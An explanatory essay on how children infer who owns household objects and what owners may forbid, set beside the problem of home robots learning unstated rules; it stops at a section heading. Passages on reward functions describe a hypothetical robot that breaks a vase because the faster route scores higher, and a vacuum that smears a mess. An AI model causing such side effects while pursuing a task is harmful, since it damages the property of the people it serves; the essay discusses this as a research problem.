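# Learning unstated prohibitions: how children infer ownership and permission, and whether machines can do the same in a home

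## What is an unstated prohibition, and why is it hard to learn?

An unstated prohibition is a rule against doing something, which people in a place expect newcomers to follow without being told. Homes have many such rules. In most homes, nobody has had to tell a guest not to read the letters on the hall table, or a babysitter not to throw out the drawings on the fridge. Developmental psychologists study how young children come to follow such rules. Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence are also interested, because a machine that tidies a home will handle other people's things all day with very little instruction about them.

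An unstated prohibition may still be possible to put into words. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) distinguishes explicit norms, which people can put into words, from implicit norms, which they cannot reduce to a single standard even when they agree about which acts violate them. "Do not use my mug" is an explicit norm in this sense, even if the mug's owner has never said it. Some household rules are closer to implicit norms (few hosts could say exactly how long a visitor may linger in a bedroom doorway), but most could be written in a short note.

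Two recent tests of AI systems in simulated everyday settings differ in whether they state the norms the robot should follow. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates weeks of family life and gives the robot the household's rules. One part, about a family celebrating the Korean Lunar New Year, measures whether the robot follows norms it was explicitly given. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) leaves the norm out of the instruction, so the robot must infer it from what it can see. In each of the 550 scenes, the robot can reach its goal whether it keeps or breaks the norm, so reaching the goal doesn't show that it kept the norm. Two of the eleven task types concern private rooms and other people's belongings.

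### A robot's first day in a shared flat

Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat, and on a robot's first day there, Ana asks it to clear the living room. A vase is in the robot's path, Ana's mug is on her desk, and the door to Ben's bedroom is open. Neither Ana nor Ben has mentioned the vase, the mug or the bedroom, but a different kind of prohibition applies to each.

The vase comes under a rule against damage. Ana, Ben and the robot should all avoid knocking it over, and it hardly matters whose it is, so a robot with no notion of property could still get this right. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used a similar example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They imagined a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in the way, and predicted that it would probably knock the vase over.

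Ana's mug falls under a rule against using or moving what belongs to someone else. The rule applies even when nothing is damaged. Ben could annoy Ana by drinking from the mug, even if he washed it and put it back exactly where it stood. The rule is also agent-relative, meaning that it binds some people and not others, so Ana may use the mug whenever she likes. Its limits can be unclear, too. If the mug is dirty, carrying it to the sink may be what Ana meant by clearing up.

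The robot is not allowed to enter Ben's bedroom. It would break this rule by going in, even if it moved nothing and came straight back out. Property law has a similar rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004), other people must not take or damage a person's pen without consent, while the obligations that protect land include a duty not to enter it.

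Ben may well rent his bedroom, in which case he doesn't legally own it, but he still has a say over who comes in. The psychologist Ori Friedman (2025), in *Ownership*, distinguishes legal ownership, which other people recognise, from psychological ownership, the feeling that something is yours. A regular at the library may feel that one table is "his spot", but few people would take his side if he told a stranger to move. Ben's claim to his bedroom is much stronger, because Ana would take his side.

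### Who owns what, and what owning entails

Friedman defines ownership as a relationship between an agent and the items that people regard as the agent's property, one that typically gives the agent rights that others lack. Writers often list three such rights: to use the thing, to decide whether others may use it, and to give or sell it. A single ownership relationship can therefore create several prohibitions. For example, a neighbour who learns who owns a shed learns something about both who may store things in it and who may go inside.

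The parts of ownership that matter most to a newcomer are everyone else's duty not to use the owner's things and the owner's power to lift that duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dinner invitation, which permits a visit that would otherwise be a trespass. The full mug rule is therefore that nobody but Ana may use the mug unless she agrees. She may have agreed years ago, or with a nod across the kitchen that the robot never saw.

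Theorists disagree about how closely ownership is tied to the rules that come with it. Many jurists treat ownership as a bundle of separate rights that varies from case to case, and some even hold that the word "owner" conveys no exact information about anyone's rights. Their opponents hold that ownership is a substantial relation between a person and a thing. *Is Mind-Reading Involved in Ownership Judgments* (2025), published in *Cognitive Science*, offers a third view, describing ownership as a relationship between people about resources, not between people and resources.

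The dispute affects how much a home robot has to learn, because the rights that come with ownership vary from object to object in a real flat. Ana may own the sofa, the mug and a toothbrush, while Ben sits on the sofa every evening, asks before he borrows the mug and never touches the toothbrush. A robot that knew Ana owned all three would still have to learn a separate rule for Ben for each object, which it would hardly need to do if ownership were one fixed package of rights.

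So the newcomer has to learn both who owns what and what that ownership entails for everyone else. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) built a robot that represents the two separately. It stores the probability that each person owns each object, and separately stores rules about what nobody may do to owned objects. To show how one remark can convey both kinds of information, they describe a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and hears someone call out, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The speaker has told the robot that the mug belongs to Casey, and that this is why it should not pick the mug up.

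Suppose the speaker had only shouted "Don't!" The robot could conclude that the mug has an owner if it already knew that other people's mugs are off limits, or it could learn that rule if it already knew the mug was Casey's. If it knew neither, it could just as well take the shout to mean that the mug was hot or dirty.

The number of objects makes this harder. Goulding and Friedman (2018), in *The Development of Territory-Based Inferences of Ownership*, point out that people meet too many objects in daily life to learn who owns each one, and that the owner is often not there to ask. Objects of the same kind can also need different treatment. Tan and colleagues note that a robot that collects rubbish should throw away an empty soda can but not an unopened one. The learner needs a way to generalize from a few known cases to thousands of unknown ones.

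### Why instructions leave prohibitions out

Ana could, in principle, have listed everything the robot must not do. Nobody does this, for a reason that resembles an old difficulty in AI called the frame problem. McCarthy and Hayes posed it in 1969 as a problem in logic, asking how a programmer can describe what an action changes without also writing out everything it leaves alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules. Painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, anybody would say that it is blue and in the garden. The two rules alone prove only that it is in the garden, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

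The programmer can add a statement that moving an object doesn't change its colour, and another that painting it doesn't change its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a world with 20 actions and 100 properties would need close to 2,000 of these statements. Logicians avoided this by formalising a default, the "common sense law of inertia", which assumes that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. This took some decades, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the narrow problem as more or less solved.

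Instructions are lopsided in the same way. A task specifies the few things that should change, while nearly everything else should stay as it is. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) apply the frame problem to instructions in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. In their example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to add that it should not break the vases along the way. They suggest that people forget to state preferences when those preferences are already satisfied. The vases are intact, so nothing in the room prompts Alice to mention them. Ana likewise has nothing to remind her of the vase, though she would think of it straight away if it were lying in pieces.

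The manufacturer cannot fill the gap in advance either. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. The machine was doing its job, but its designers had not foreseen that situation and could not have foreseen all the others like it.

The logicians' law of inertia is a mostly true prediction about what will happen, but it fails as a rule of conduct under which a robot leaves everything alone except what the task requires. Clearing a living room means moving things, many of which belong to somebody, so the robot would have to know which moves the task permits before it could apply the rule. The rule also doesn't prohibit rolling through Ben's bedroom, because that leaves everything where it was.

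The remaining problem is relevance, which philosophers regard as the deeper part of the frame problem and which nobody claims to have solved as neatly as the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled, whereas if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that part of the shelf is now bare. In the flat, the fact that the desk is Ana's matters a great deal for the mug and not at all for the vase, but the robot can't learn this from an instruction to clear the room.

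### Reward functions, and reading them backwards

Much of the research on machines frames these questions in terms of reward. A reward function is a numerical score over states or actions that represents an agent's goals. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high total score. Suppose the designers score the robot on how much of the living-room floor is clear, with a small bonus for speed. The robot gets the same score for clearing the room whether or not it breaks the vase, but the route through the vase is quicker, so breaking it earns a higher total.

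A designer who anticipates that a robot might break a vase can deduct points for it. But Amodei and colleagues point out that the designer would also have to anticipate many other kinds of damage, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging a wall. They suggest that the designer really meant something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", but nobody has a list of those constraints.

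Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a score, called a reward function, from what somebody does, instead of asking anyone to write it down. It assumes that the person was acting to increase that score. People make this kind of inference all the time. If a woman walks past the coffee shop on her corner to reach one much further away, an onlooker concludes that she prefers the distant shop, because she would otherwise have no reason to walk further. Smith-Flores, Doerksen and colleagues use that example in *Children consider costs to owners when reasoning about ownership transgressions* to explain a theory of how children reason about other people's minds.

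The version that Shah and colleagues build on allows for human error by assuming that people choose almost at random when two options are about equally good, and nearly always choose the better option when the difference is large. A long detour is therefore stronger evidence of a preference than a choice that makes little difference. If Ben walks around the vase every morning when the straight line would be shorter, he probably cares about not breaking it. If Ben never drinks from Ana's mug, the evidence is less clear, because he may be respecting her property or just like his own mug better. When Ana drinks from it, a method that uses one score for everybody will infer that using the mug is fine for Ben too.

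On its first day, the robot hasn't watched anyone. Shah and colleagues try to get around this with an algorithm, RLSP, that infers what people want from how they left a room. Other robots receive their task in ordinary language and rely on a large AI model to plan the steps. Unlike a hand-written score, such a model has presumably been trained on many sentences about vases and bedrooms, but Ana's request is still just as incomplete.

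### What a visiting four-year-old might work out

Instead of the robot, Ana could ask a four-year-old who has never been to the flat to help clear the living room. Children of that age already know a fair amount about property. *Property Values*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that two-year-olds can identify who owns an object, and that three-year-olds protest when a puppet threatens to take someone else's things or throw them away. In an experiment described in *Ownership Rights*, by Nancekivell, Millar and colleagues, researchers asked preschoolers only what a person *could* do with an object. When the object belonged to someone else, the children named few uses and often remarked, unprompted, that using it was not allowed.

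Children also judge some actions involving another person's property to be worse than others. Smith-Flores and colleagues asked 72 children aged three to eight to rate what one character did with another's property, from 1 (very good) to 4 (very bad). Looking at the property or thinking about it received an average rating of 2.2, touching it or drawing on it 3.2, and taking it home or eating it 3.6.

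So the child would probably go around the vase. If she knew whose desk it was, she could guess that the mug was Ana's, since children her age tend to assume that an object belongs to the person whose territory it is in. She might then leave it alone or ask. Predicting what she would do at Ben's bedroom takes more extrapolation, because these experiments were about lawns, crayons and teddy bears, and none tested a child at a stranger's open door. They also measured what children judge and protest about, but a four-year-old who knows the mug is Ana's may still pick it up.

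The child also has earlier teaching to draw on. Smetana, Kochanska and Chuang (2000), in *Mothers' Conceptions of Everyday Rules for Young Toddlers*, found that safety and protecting property were among the main subjects of the rules mothers set. Nobody has told this child the rules in Ana's flat, but people have been telling her not to touch things for most of her life. A fair comparison should give the machine some equivalent of that teaching.

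To reach the child's answer, the robot would need something different for the vase, the mug and the bedroom. For the vase, it needs only a reason to prefer whole vases to broken ones. For the mug, it needs to know who owns it, what other people may do with the owner's things, and have some idea of whether Ana's request lifted that rule. For the bedroom, it has to connect the room with Ben and not mistake an open door for an invitation. The robot may be able to see some of this in the flat. *Traces of Our Past* reviews evidence that people, from early in life, infer others' presence and goals from the marks they leave on their surroundings. A flat where two people live is full of such marks, including the unbroken vase and whatever else lies on Ana's desk. Whether Ben minds visitors is harder to see, because his door would look the same either way.

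## How do children work out who owns an object?

A child can't tell whose mug it is just by looking at it, so she has to use other cues, such as who had it first, who decides what is done with it, where it is, or what somebody said about it. Psychologists have tested these cues one at a time, mostly by telling children a story about two characters and one toy and then asking whose toy it is.

Any of the cues can be wrong. *Young Children's Understanding of Ownership*, a 2013 review by Nancekivell, Van de Vondervoort and Friedman, gives the example of a neighbour who uses a spade and keeps it in her garage. The spade is probably hers, but she may have borrowed it.

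### The first person to have it

Friedman and Neary (2008), in *Determining who owns what*, told preschoolers stories in which one character has a toy and then another has it, without saying whose it is. Three- and four-year-olds answered that it belonged to the character who had it first. Psychologists call this the first-possession heuristic, the assumption that an object belongs to the first person known to have had it, whoever holds it later. Two-year-olds gave the same answer only if the toy lay between the two characters when the experimenter asked, perhaps because a toy lying next to the second character looked like hers.

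Friedman and Neary's third experiment ruled out the possibility that children answer this way simply by naming whichever character they first connected with the toy, without thinking about ownership. Malcolm, Defeyter and Friedman (2014), in *Children and adults use gender-and age-stereotypes in ownership judgments*, later found the same bias in children and adults, and only for questions about ownership.

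Friedman, van de Vondervoort and colleagues (2013), in *First possession, history, and young children's ownership judgments*, argue that children treat first possession as evidence about an object's past, rather than caring about it as such. Most objects already belong to someone before a story begins, and a character who has one in the opening scene probably brought it along. In the first experiment, 85 children aged three to five relied on first possession when a character had the object from the start, but not when she was merely the first to pick it up. In the second, 32 five-year-olds took account of information about a person's past contact with an object but ignored information about future contact.

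If this is right, a child who sees Ben come out of the kitchen already holding the mug should assume it is his, but a child who sees him pick it up from the draining board should draw no conclusion about whose it is. Later results fit the account only in part. *The role of age, theory of mind, and linguistic ability* (McDermott and Noles, 2018) used animated stories in which a toy started midway between the characters. Four-year-olds chose the first possessor in exactly half the stories, as the account predicts. But five-year-olds chose the first possessor in about three-quarters of the stories, although they had only seen that character reach the toy first.

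Kanngiesser, Rossano and Tomasello (2015), in *Late emergence of the first possession heuristic*, showed children silent videos of two women with a ball or a necklace. The first woman either walked in with the object or picked it up off the ground, and which of these she did made no significant difference. The videos are a weak test of the account, because only 24 of the children were German and the rest were from rural Kenya, where children use first possession much later. Still, five-year-olds may well give some weight to someone merely picking up an object, and one who watched Ben at the draining board might decide that the mug was his.

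### When the first owner gives it away

The rule that the first possessor owns an object fails when the object permanently changes owner. In Friedman and Neary's fourth experiment, three- and four-year-olds had trouble setting this heuristic aside even when they had evidence that the first possessor was not the owner. A fifth experiment showed that they could do so in at least some situations. In these stories, one character gave a toy to the other, and children reliably named the recipient as the owner only when the toy came in a wrapped box. Blake and Harris (2009), in *Children's understanding of ownership transfers*, suspected that even this might not show an understanding of giving, since children may think that a wrapped birthday present belongs to the birthday child from the start.

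In their own stories, Blake and Harris made it clear who owned the toy first by having a doll find it in her bedroom. In one story, she wrapped the toy and gave it to another doll at a birthday party. In the other, she left it in a park while she got a drink, and the other doll took it. The experimenter asked 179 children aged two to five whose toy it was now, who could take it home and whether it had to go back. Half of the two-year-olds favoured the first possessor in both stories. The proportion fell to 29% at age three, 15% at four and 8% at five. The two-year-olds did well on the theft story, but this doesn't show that they understood theft, because a child who always names the first possessor would also answer correctly.

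Blake and Harris concluded that children have a mature understanding of ownership transfers by the age of five. Noles and Keil (2019), in *Exploring the first possessor bias in children*, doubted this because five-year-olds know what happens at birthday parties and could have relied on that knowledge to answer. They wrote new stories without birthdays or wrapping paper, added sales, loans, losses and discarded objects, and tested older children. After a plain gift from one adult to another, 65% of the seven- and eight-year-olds said the giver still owned the object, and after a sale, 45% said the seller did. Among nine- and ten-year-olds, both figures were 5%.

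The mistake disappeared when children took part in the exchange themselves. When an experimenter gave or sold small objects to another group of seven- and eight-year-olds, none said she still owned them. Each group had 20 children or fewer, with a single story about a gift, so the percentages are rough. But McDermott and Noles found the same difficulty in younger children. When one character gave another a toy "as a present", with no party, five-year-olds picked the recipient as the owner in an average of only 1.4 out of four stories.

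A visitor to a home is a third party to nearly every change of ownership there. If Ben bought a mug and gave it to Ana last year, a child who heard about it could easily conclude that the mug was still Ben's, even at an age when the child would never make that mistake about presents she had been given herself.

Children learn who owns lost and discarded things later than they learn about theft and gifts. Li, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Who Is the Rightful Owner?*, told preschoolers in Shanghai about a gift, a theft, a toy forgotten on a bus and a toy thrown away beside a bin. Three-year-olds understood that stealing a toy does not make it yours. Children judged gifts correctly from the age of four, and lost and abandoned toys only from five. The abandoned toy was hardest for the three-year-olds, who averaged one right answer out of three, and many of them thought that anything that changes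 hands should eventually go back. This mistake is at least a cautious one for a child helping to clear a room, because she will keep some rubbish but won't throw out anything that Ana wants.

### Who decides whether others may use it

Owners decide whether other people can use their things, so someone who makes that decision about an object is probably its owner. *Preschoolers Infer Ownership From "Control of Permission"* (Neary, Friedman and Burnstein, 2009) tested whether children reason this way. In the first experiment, one character granted or denied another permission to use an object. Four- and five-year-olds said that the object belonged to the character who had decided, while three-year-olds did not favour either character.

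Neary and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether the older children were only picking whichever character got her way. One character always stopped the other from using the object, either by refusing permission or by other means. Older three-year-olds took her for the owner only when she had refused permission, while younger three-year-olds chose at random. In the flat, this would be the difference between Ana telling Ben to use another mug and Ana happening to have put this one out of his reach.

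Four-year-olds seem to find control of permission an easier cue than first possession. In McDermott and Noles's study, the four-year-olds who were at chance on first possession used control of permission correctly in an average of 2.8 out of four stories. Nancekivell, Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Evidence for Progressions in Ownership Reasoning over the Preschool Period*, gave 72 children four ownership tasks to see whether the skills appear in a fixed order. Children could first identify the owners of familiar objects, then use control of permission, then follow transfers, and finally track who owned which of several identical objects. This order accounted for 82% of the children's performance. The study was exploratory, and the children were all nearly three or nearly five, so it is better evidence for the order of the skills than for the age at which each appears.

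Older children also connect ownership with control when the thing owned is not physical, such as personal information. Nancekivell, Vanstone and Nishikiori (2026), in *Data ownership judgments in childhood*, told 218 children aged five to twelve about someone who shares information with an app, and asked who the information belonged to or who was in charge of it. By middle childhood, children thought that users owned their personal information and were entitled to control it.

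This cue can mislead because people give permission on each other's behalf. If Ana is out and Ben tells the visiting child she can use Ana's blue mug, he will look like its owner. The cue also works only if the child is there when somebody asks for permission. Nobody will use or discuss most of the objects in the flat during her visit, so she needs a different kind of cue for those.

### Where it is

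Children can use territory to infer who owns objects that nobody is using or talking about. A child who knows whose garden she is looking at can infer the owner of everything in it at once. Goulding and Friedman point out that first possession and control of permission don't let her infer the owner of so many objects together.

Goulding and Friedman ran six experiments with 504 children, all using pictures of two houses on opposite sides of a road. In the first, each lawn had a chair, a lawnmower, a tree and some flowers, and a man stood in front of his own house. Three-year-olds said that he owned the things on his own lawn 91% of the time, and denied that he owned the things on his neighbour's lawn 65% of the time. To test whether children were going by how near he was to each object, Goulding and Friedman showed another group the man standing on his neighbour's side and told them he was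 visiting. These three-year-olds still said that he owned the things on his own lawn 92% of the time, but they were at chance on whether he owned the neighbour's things around him. They were much surer of what was his than of what wasn't.

Children may judge that a man owns something on his land even if he did nothing to get it and doesn't know it is there. In one story, seeds blew onto a man's lawn and another lawn while he was away, and grew into flowers and ugly plants. Children were more likely to say that he owned the plants on his own lawn. Which lawn the plants were on made no difference to whether children thought he liked them, so they weren't just saying yes to every question about things near his house. Four- and five-year-olds also mostly agreed that he owned gold and diamonds buried under his grass that he didn't know about.

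But objects move, and children younger than four don't seem to allow for this. In another experiment, a dog carried toys and tools from one lawn to another. Four- and five-year-olds said that an object belonged to the owner of the lawn it came from (76% and 91% of answers), while three-year-olds tended to say it belonged to the owner of the lawn where it ended up (60%). When the dog brought something from "far away" and left it on a man's lawn, five-year-olds mostly denied that it was his, even though they didn't know whose it was. Four-year-olds were undecided.

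A five-year-old who watches Ben carry the mug from Ana's desk to his bedroom should still think it's Ana's, but a three-year-old may well think it now belongs to Ben. If neither child sees Ben move the mug, their only clue to who owns it is that it's in his bedroom.

Goulding and Friedman suggest that children might apply the same reasoning to desks and bedrooms, which seems plausible, but they tested only lawns. They also note that adults who hear about a valuable object found on somebody's land usually side with the landowner over the finder, unless the place is public, such as a shop. The living room that Ana and Ben share falls somewhere between a public place and one person's lawn. To apply the reasoning there, a child would have to treat the desk as Ana's territory inside a room that belongs to nobody in particular.

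### What kind of thing it is, and who made it

Children also use stereotypes about gender and age to infer who owns an object. According to the review by Nancekivell and colleagues, children as young as three judge that a doll belongs to a girl rather than a boy, and that a computer belongs to an adult rather than a child. Malcolm and colleagues tested cases where these stereotypes conflicted with first possession, using gender in one experiment and age in another, and found that both preschoolers and adults followed the stereotypes. A child who sees a boy with a doll, and then a girl with it, may therefore decide that the doll is the girl's.

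Stereotypes are often right, which is presumably why children pick them up, but they fail for people who don't fit them. If Ana's mug has a football crest, a child may well think it is Ben's. One question raised in the review, and unanswered at the time, was whether children would still assign the doll to a girl if they knew that the boy had received it as a gift.

From about three, children also think that man-made things are more likely to have an owner than natural ones, even when they have never seen that kind of object before. This cue doesn't identify the owner. Children may be reasoning about the object's past, since somebody must have made a chair but nobody had to make a pebble. Location can outweigh this cue. In the first lawn experiment, three-year-olds attributed the tree and flowers to the man about as readily as the chair and lawnmower. A child should therefore be more likely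 to think a pebble has an owner if it is on Ana's desk than if it is on the hall floor, where it could have come in on a shoe.

If people can come to own a thing by making it, a child can reasonably guess that the maker is the owner. The review reports that four- and five-year-olds who hear that a girl owns a drawing often explain that she made it, while three-year-olds do not. Younger children may give more weight to labour than adults do. Some three- and four-year-olds think that a person who shapes someone else's playdough into a duck then owns the duck, but adults do not.

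Accounts of the evidence from outside Europe and North America conflict on whether labour affects children's judgements of ownership. Kanngiesser and colleagues cite work in which Japanese preschoolers, like British ones, transferred ownership to the person who did the creative work. But Li and colleagues cite research by the same group as showing that Japanese and Chinese children had no preference for creators.

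### What somebody says about it

People can also tell a child who owns an object. What they say sometimes conflicts with what the child sees. *Possession is not always the law* (Blake, Ganea and Harris, 2012) examines such conflicts in a study of 391 children aged two and a half to six.

The experimenter acted out the stories with dolls. When nobody was holding the toy, children of all ages used a remark such as "That's Sally's ball" to identify the owner. In the conflict stories, the child saw Billy playing with the ball while the experimenter said that it was Sally's. Blake and colleagues combined the results of two experiments and counted how many children consistently followed the remark and how many consistently chose the doll holding the toy. Among two-year-olds, 21% followed the remark and 31% followed possession. The share who followed the remark rose with age, to 36% at three (against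 28% for possession), 54% at four (against 24%) and 81% at five (against 4%). The remaining children guessed, named the last doll mentioned or followed no clear pattern.

It made no significant difference whether the children heard the remark before or after they saw Billy with the ball. Blake and colleagues take this as evidence that the younger children weren't just failing to update a first impression. No age group had a majority who followed a strong rule in favour of possession. The researchers suggest that children learn to trust claims of ownership by dealing with people outside the home. The lesson is less clear at home, because parents who step in when children fight over a toy often ask the owner to share it.

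Children's judgments may also depend on who is speaking. When Sally said "That's my ball" while Billy held it, four-year-olds as a group were at chance, and only five-year-olds reliably believed her. Four-year-olds did better when the narrator said whose ball it was, but the experiment with Sally's own claim was much smaller (79 children against 228), so the difference may not be real. Children might reasonably be a little wary of "mine", since they have heard other children say it when it wasn't true.

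### Do children everywhere use the same cues?

Nearly all the children in these experiments lived in wealthy, industrialised places, and many were recruited while visiting a science museum with their parents. In *Ownership reasoning in children across cultures*, Rochat, Robbins and colleagues (2014) tested 176 three- and five-year-olds in seven more varied settings: middle-class and poor parts of Atlanta, a university nursery in Shanghai, a village in Vanuatu, rich and poor districts of Rio de Janeiro, and the streets of Recife, where some of the children lived without adult supervision.

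In every story, two dolls fight over a toy, each shouting that it is hers. The stories differ in the reason for choosing one doll over the other. The table gives the percentage of children who chose the doll that Rochat and colleagues expected. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Reason for choosing a doll | Children who chose that doll |
|---|---|
| She made the toy | 83.6% |
| She lived near it and saw it every morning | 75.8% |
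| She was poor and had no other toys | 66.0% |
| No reason given | 53.4% |
| She grabbed it first | 47.6% |

Rochat and colleagues predicted that first contact would be the most universal cue to ownership, but it guided children's choices no better than giving no reason at all. The story, however, may have given both dolls a claim. One doll spotted the toy from a distance, and the other, who was closer, grabbed it first. A child who thought that seeing the toy first gave a doll a claim had no way to decide between them. Rochat and colleagues accept this explanation, which means the result is less damaging to the first-possession heuristic than it first appears. It does little to weaken the heuristic in the ordinary case, where one person has an object and then another has it.

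The result for creation is also ambiguous, because the doll who made the toy had handled it first and knew it best, and children may have combined these reasons. Most groups of three-year-olds were at chance even on creation, so the finding mainly concerns five-year-olds, 79% to 100% of whom chose the maker at each site. Each site had only 9 to 21 children per age group, too few to conclude much from differences between sites.

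Kanngiesser and colleagues provide a stronger challenge to the idea that the first-possession heuristic is innate. They tested 112 Kikuyu children from a farming area in Kenya where families own land, but children rarely own anything and share clothes with their siblings. Five- to seven-year-olds chose between the two women in the videos at random. Only eight- and nine-year-olds leaned towards the woman who had the object first, about as much as German five-year-olds did. The younger children had followed the story but didn't treat having the object first as a reason to call someone the owner. When asked which woman had the ball first, 20 five-year-olds answered correctly 81% of the time. The German children were only marginally above chance in choosing the first possessor as the owner, so the heuristic may be weaker in silent videos than in stories that an adult narrates.

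Growing up among private property seems to matter, but it's harder to say what changes in the child. One candidate is theory of mind, the ability to understand what other people know, want and believe, which develops quickly between three and five. McDermott and Noles gave 54 children tests of theory of mind and language alongside the ownership stories. Older children did better on ownership, but once age was taken into account, neither set of scores predicted how well a child would do. Rochat and colleagues had already found no link between ownership judgments and a simpler test of whether children understand false beliefs. Children can apparently work out who owns an object without being especially good at working out what the owner thinks, though both samples were modest and could have missed a weak link.

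### Which cue settles it for Ana's mug

When the four-year-old walks into the living room, the mug is on Ana's desk and nobody is near it. The child hasn't seen anyone use it or give permission, and nobody has mentioned it, so the desk is the only cue that the mug is Ana's. She can expect the mug to have an owner because it is man-made, but so is nearly everything else in the room.

If Ben then comes in and drinks from the mug, the child has two cues that disagree. Most experiments tested one cue alone or set it against first possession. Children tended to give less weight to first possession than to stereotypes, to what they knew about an object's past and, by the age of five, to a plain statement of ownership. None of these studies tested what children think when an object is on one person's desk and someone else uses it. The five-year-olds who watched the dog would probably still think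 the mug was Ana's, since they cared where a thing had come from. A remark from Ben, such as "I've borrowed Ana's mug again", would settle the question for most five-year-olds but for only about half of the four-year-olds.

The review by Nancekivell and colleagues leaves open whether children follow principles or patterns. A child may connect permission with ownership because she understands that owners have the right to decide, or merely because the people she has seen deciding were usually the owners. The difference matters in unusual cases, such as when Ben gives permission to use something that belongs to Ana. A child who understands the right can also understand that Ana might have lent it to Ben for the weekend, while a child who has only noticed the pattern can't distinguish Ben's permission from an owner's.

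The table gives the age at which most children in these studies began to use each cue, and one way the cue could mislead a visitor in the flat.

| Cue | Age | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| First possession | About 3, but 8 to 9 among Kikuyu children | Ben was already drinking from Ana's mug when the child arrived |
| Control of permission | Late 3 to 4 | Ana is out, and Ben tells the child she may use the mug |
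| Territory | 3, and from 4 with attention to where an object came from | Ben took the mug to his bedroom before the child arrived |
| Gender and age stereotypes | 3 | The mug has a football crest, and Ana is the football fan |
| Man-made or natural | 3 | Ana's favourite pebble, on the hall floor, looks like nobody's |
| Labour and creation | 3 to 4 in some studies, 5 across cultures | Ben made the mug at a pottery class and gave it to Ana |
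| Spoken claim | 2 on its own, 4 to 5 against visible possession | Ben calls it "my mug" because he uses it every day |

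## How do children learn what owners may forbid and what they may touch?

Once the visiting four-year-old has worked out that the mug is Ana's, she still has to know what she may not do with it. She can presumably look at it, but whether she can pick it up, drink from it or carry it to the sink depends on what owners may forbid, and children her age have fairly definite views about that.

### Looking, touching and asking

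Stories about harmless acts are the most useful, because a child who objects to one can't be objecting to damage. Julia Van de Vondervoort and Ori Friedman told four-year-olds and adults about a boy who did things like comb a doll's hair. Sometimes the boy acted on his own things and sometimes on a girl's, and the girl either approved or disapproved. According to Nancekivell and colleagues in *Ownership Rights*, both age groups accepted whatever the boy did if the girl approved. If she disapproved, they thought it less acceptable for him to act on her things than on his own. So if Ana objects to Ben using a mug, a four-year-old should take her objection more seriously when the mug is hers than when it is Ben's.

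In three further studies, children aged four and older were more likely to say that people need permission to touch or move someone's property than to draw it or think about it. They made the same distinction for parts of the body.

This distinction between contact and no contact works better for mugs than for letters. If Ana leaves a letter open on the hall table, a visitor can read it without touching anything, and most adults would still mind. Unlike the four-year-old, the robot can read, and the children's rule about contact would allow it to read the letter.

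Among acts that involve contact, children object more when the owner loses more, as Smith-Flores and colleagues found when children rated touching, drawing on, taking and eating someone's things. But children may think it's bad to draw on a notebook whoever owns it, so in an unfinished follow-up with 22 children, Smith-Flores and colleagues had the owner do the same things. On the same scale, where 4 is very bad, children rated taking or eating the object 1.86 when the owner did it and 3.48 when somebody else did. The difference was smaller for touching it or drawing on it, which they rated 2.27 for the owner and 2.77 for somebody else. Ownership matters for the serious acts, but children may dislike drawing on a notebook partly for reasons that have little to do with whose it is. This fits a finding in the 2013 review by Nancekivell and colleagues that four- and five-year-olds sometimes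 deny that owners should modify their own property or use it in new ways.

Children also make exceptions to the need for permission. Smith-Flores and colleagues cite experiments in which children and adults thought it acceptable to repair or replace someone's broken property without asking, and others in which preschoolers let a non-owner use an object to prevent harm, whatever the owner wanted. A child might therefore carry Ana's dirty mug to the sink and think of it as a favour, though this is a guess because none of these experiments involved tidying up.

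In an earlier experiment, preschoolers named few uses for an object that belonged to somebody else. Nancekivell and a colleague ran a follow-up that added an object nobody owned, and children named many uses for it, as they did for an object the character owned. *Ownership Rights* treats this as evidence that young children may think of ownership mainly as a right to keep others out, which is the part of ownership a newcomer most needs to understand. On this view, owning an object rules out some uses for everybody else without giving the owner any new ones.

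### Speaking up for an owner

Children answering questions about a story might only say what they think an adult wants to hear. Rossano, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children's understanding of violations of property rights*, instead watched how two- and three-year-olds reacted when an actor took an object for himself and then tried to throw it away. The object belonged to the actor, the child or a third party. The actor did the same thing each time, so a child who simply disliked seeing things thrown away would have protested equally in all three cases.

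Two- and three-year-olds both protested often when the object was their own, but only the three-year-olds protested more over a third party's object than over the actor's own. So between two and three, children start to defend property they have no stake in, as anyone looking after someone else's home may need to do.

Nancekivell and colleagues' review offers two explanations for the two-year-olds' silence. The children may not know that other people have rights over their things, or they may know but not care enough to step in, just as adults often fail to help a stranger. Protest is a poor measure of what a silent child thinks. In *Neural computations in children's third-party interventions*, 46 children aged three to six watched an adult wrong someone else. Only 16 protested, but 17 of the 30 who kept quiet looked uneasy or angry, so the two-year-olds may have been uneasy too.

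Children's protests over property seem to reflect more than a general readiness to correct adults. In *Does Autism Affect Children's Identification of Ownership and Defence of Ownership Rights?*, 18 of 19 typically developing children corrected an experimenter who did something odd in the warm-up. How readily a child did this was not reliably related to how often the child later protested about ownership, though a modest relationship could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

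### Permission from the wrong person

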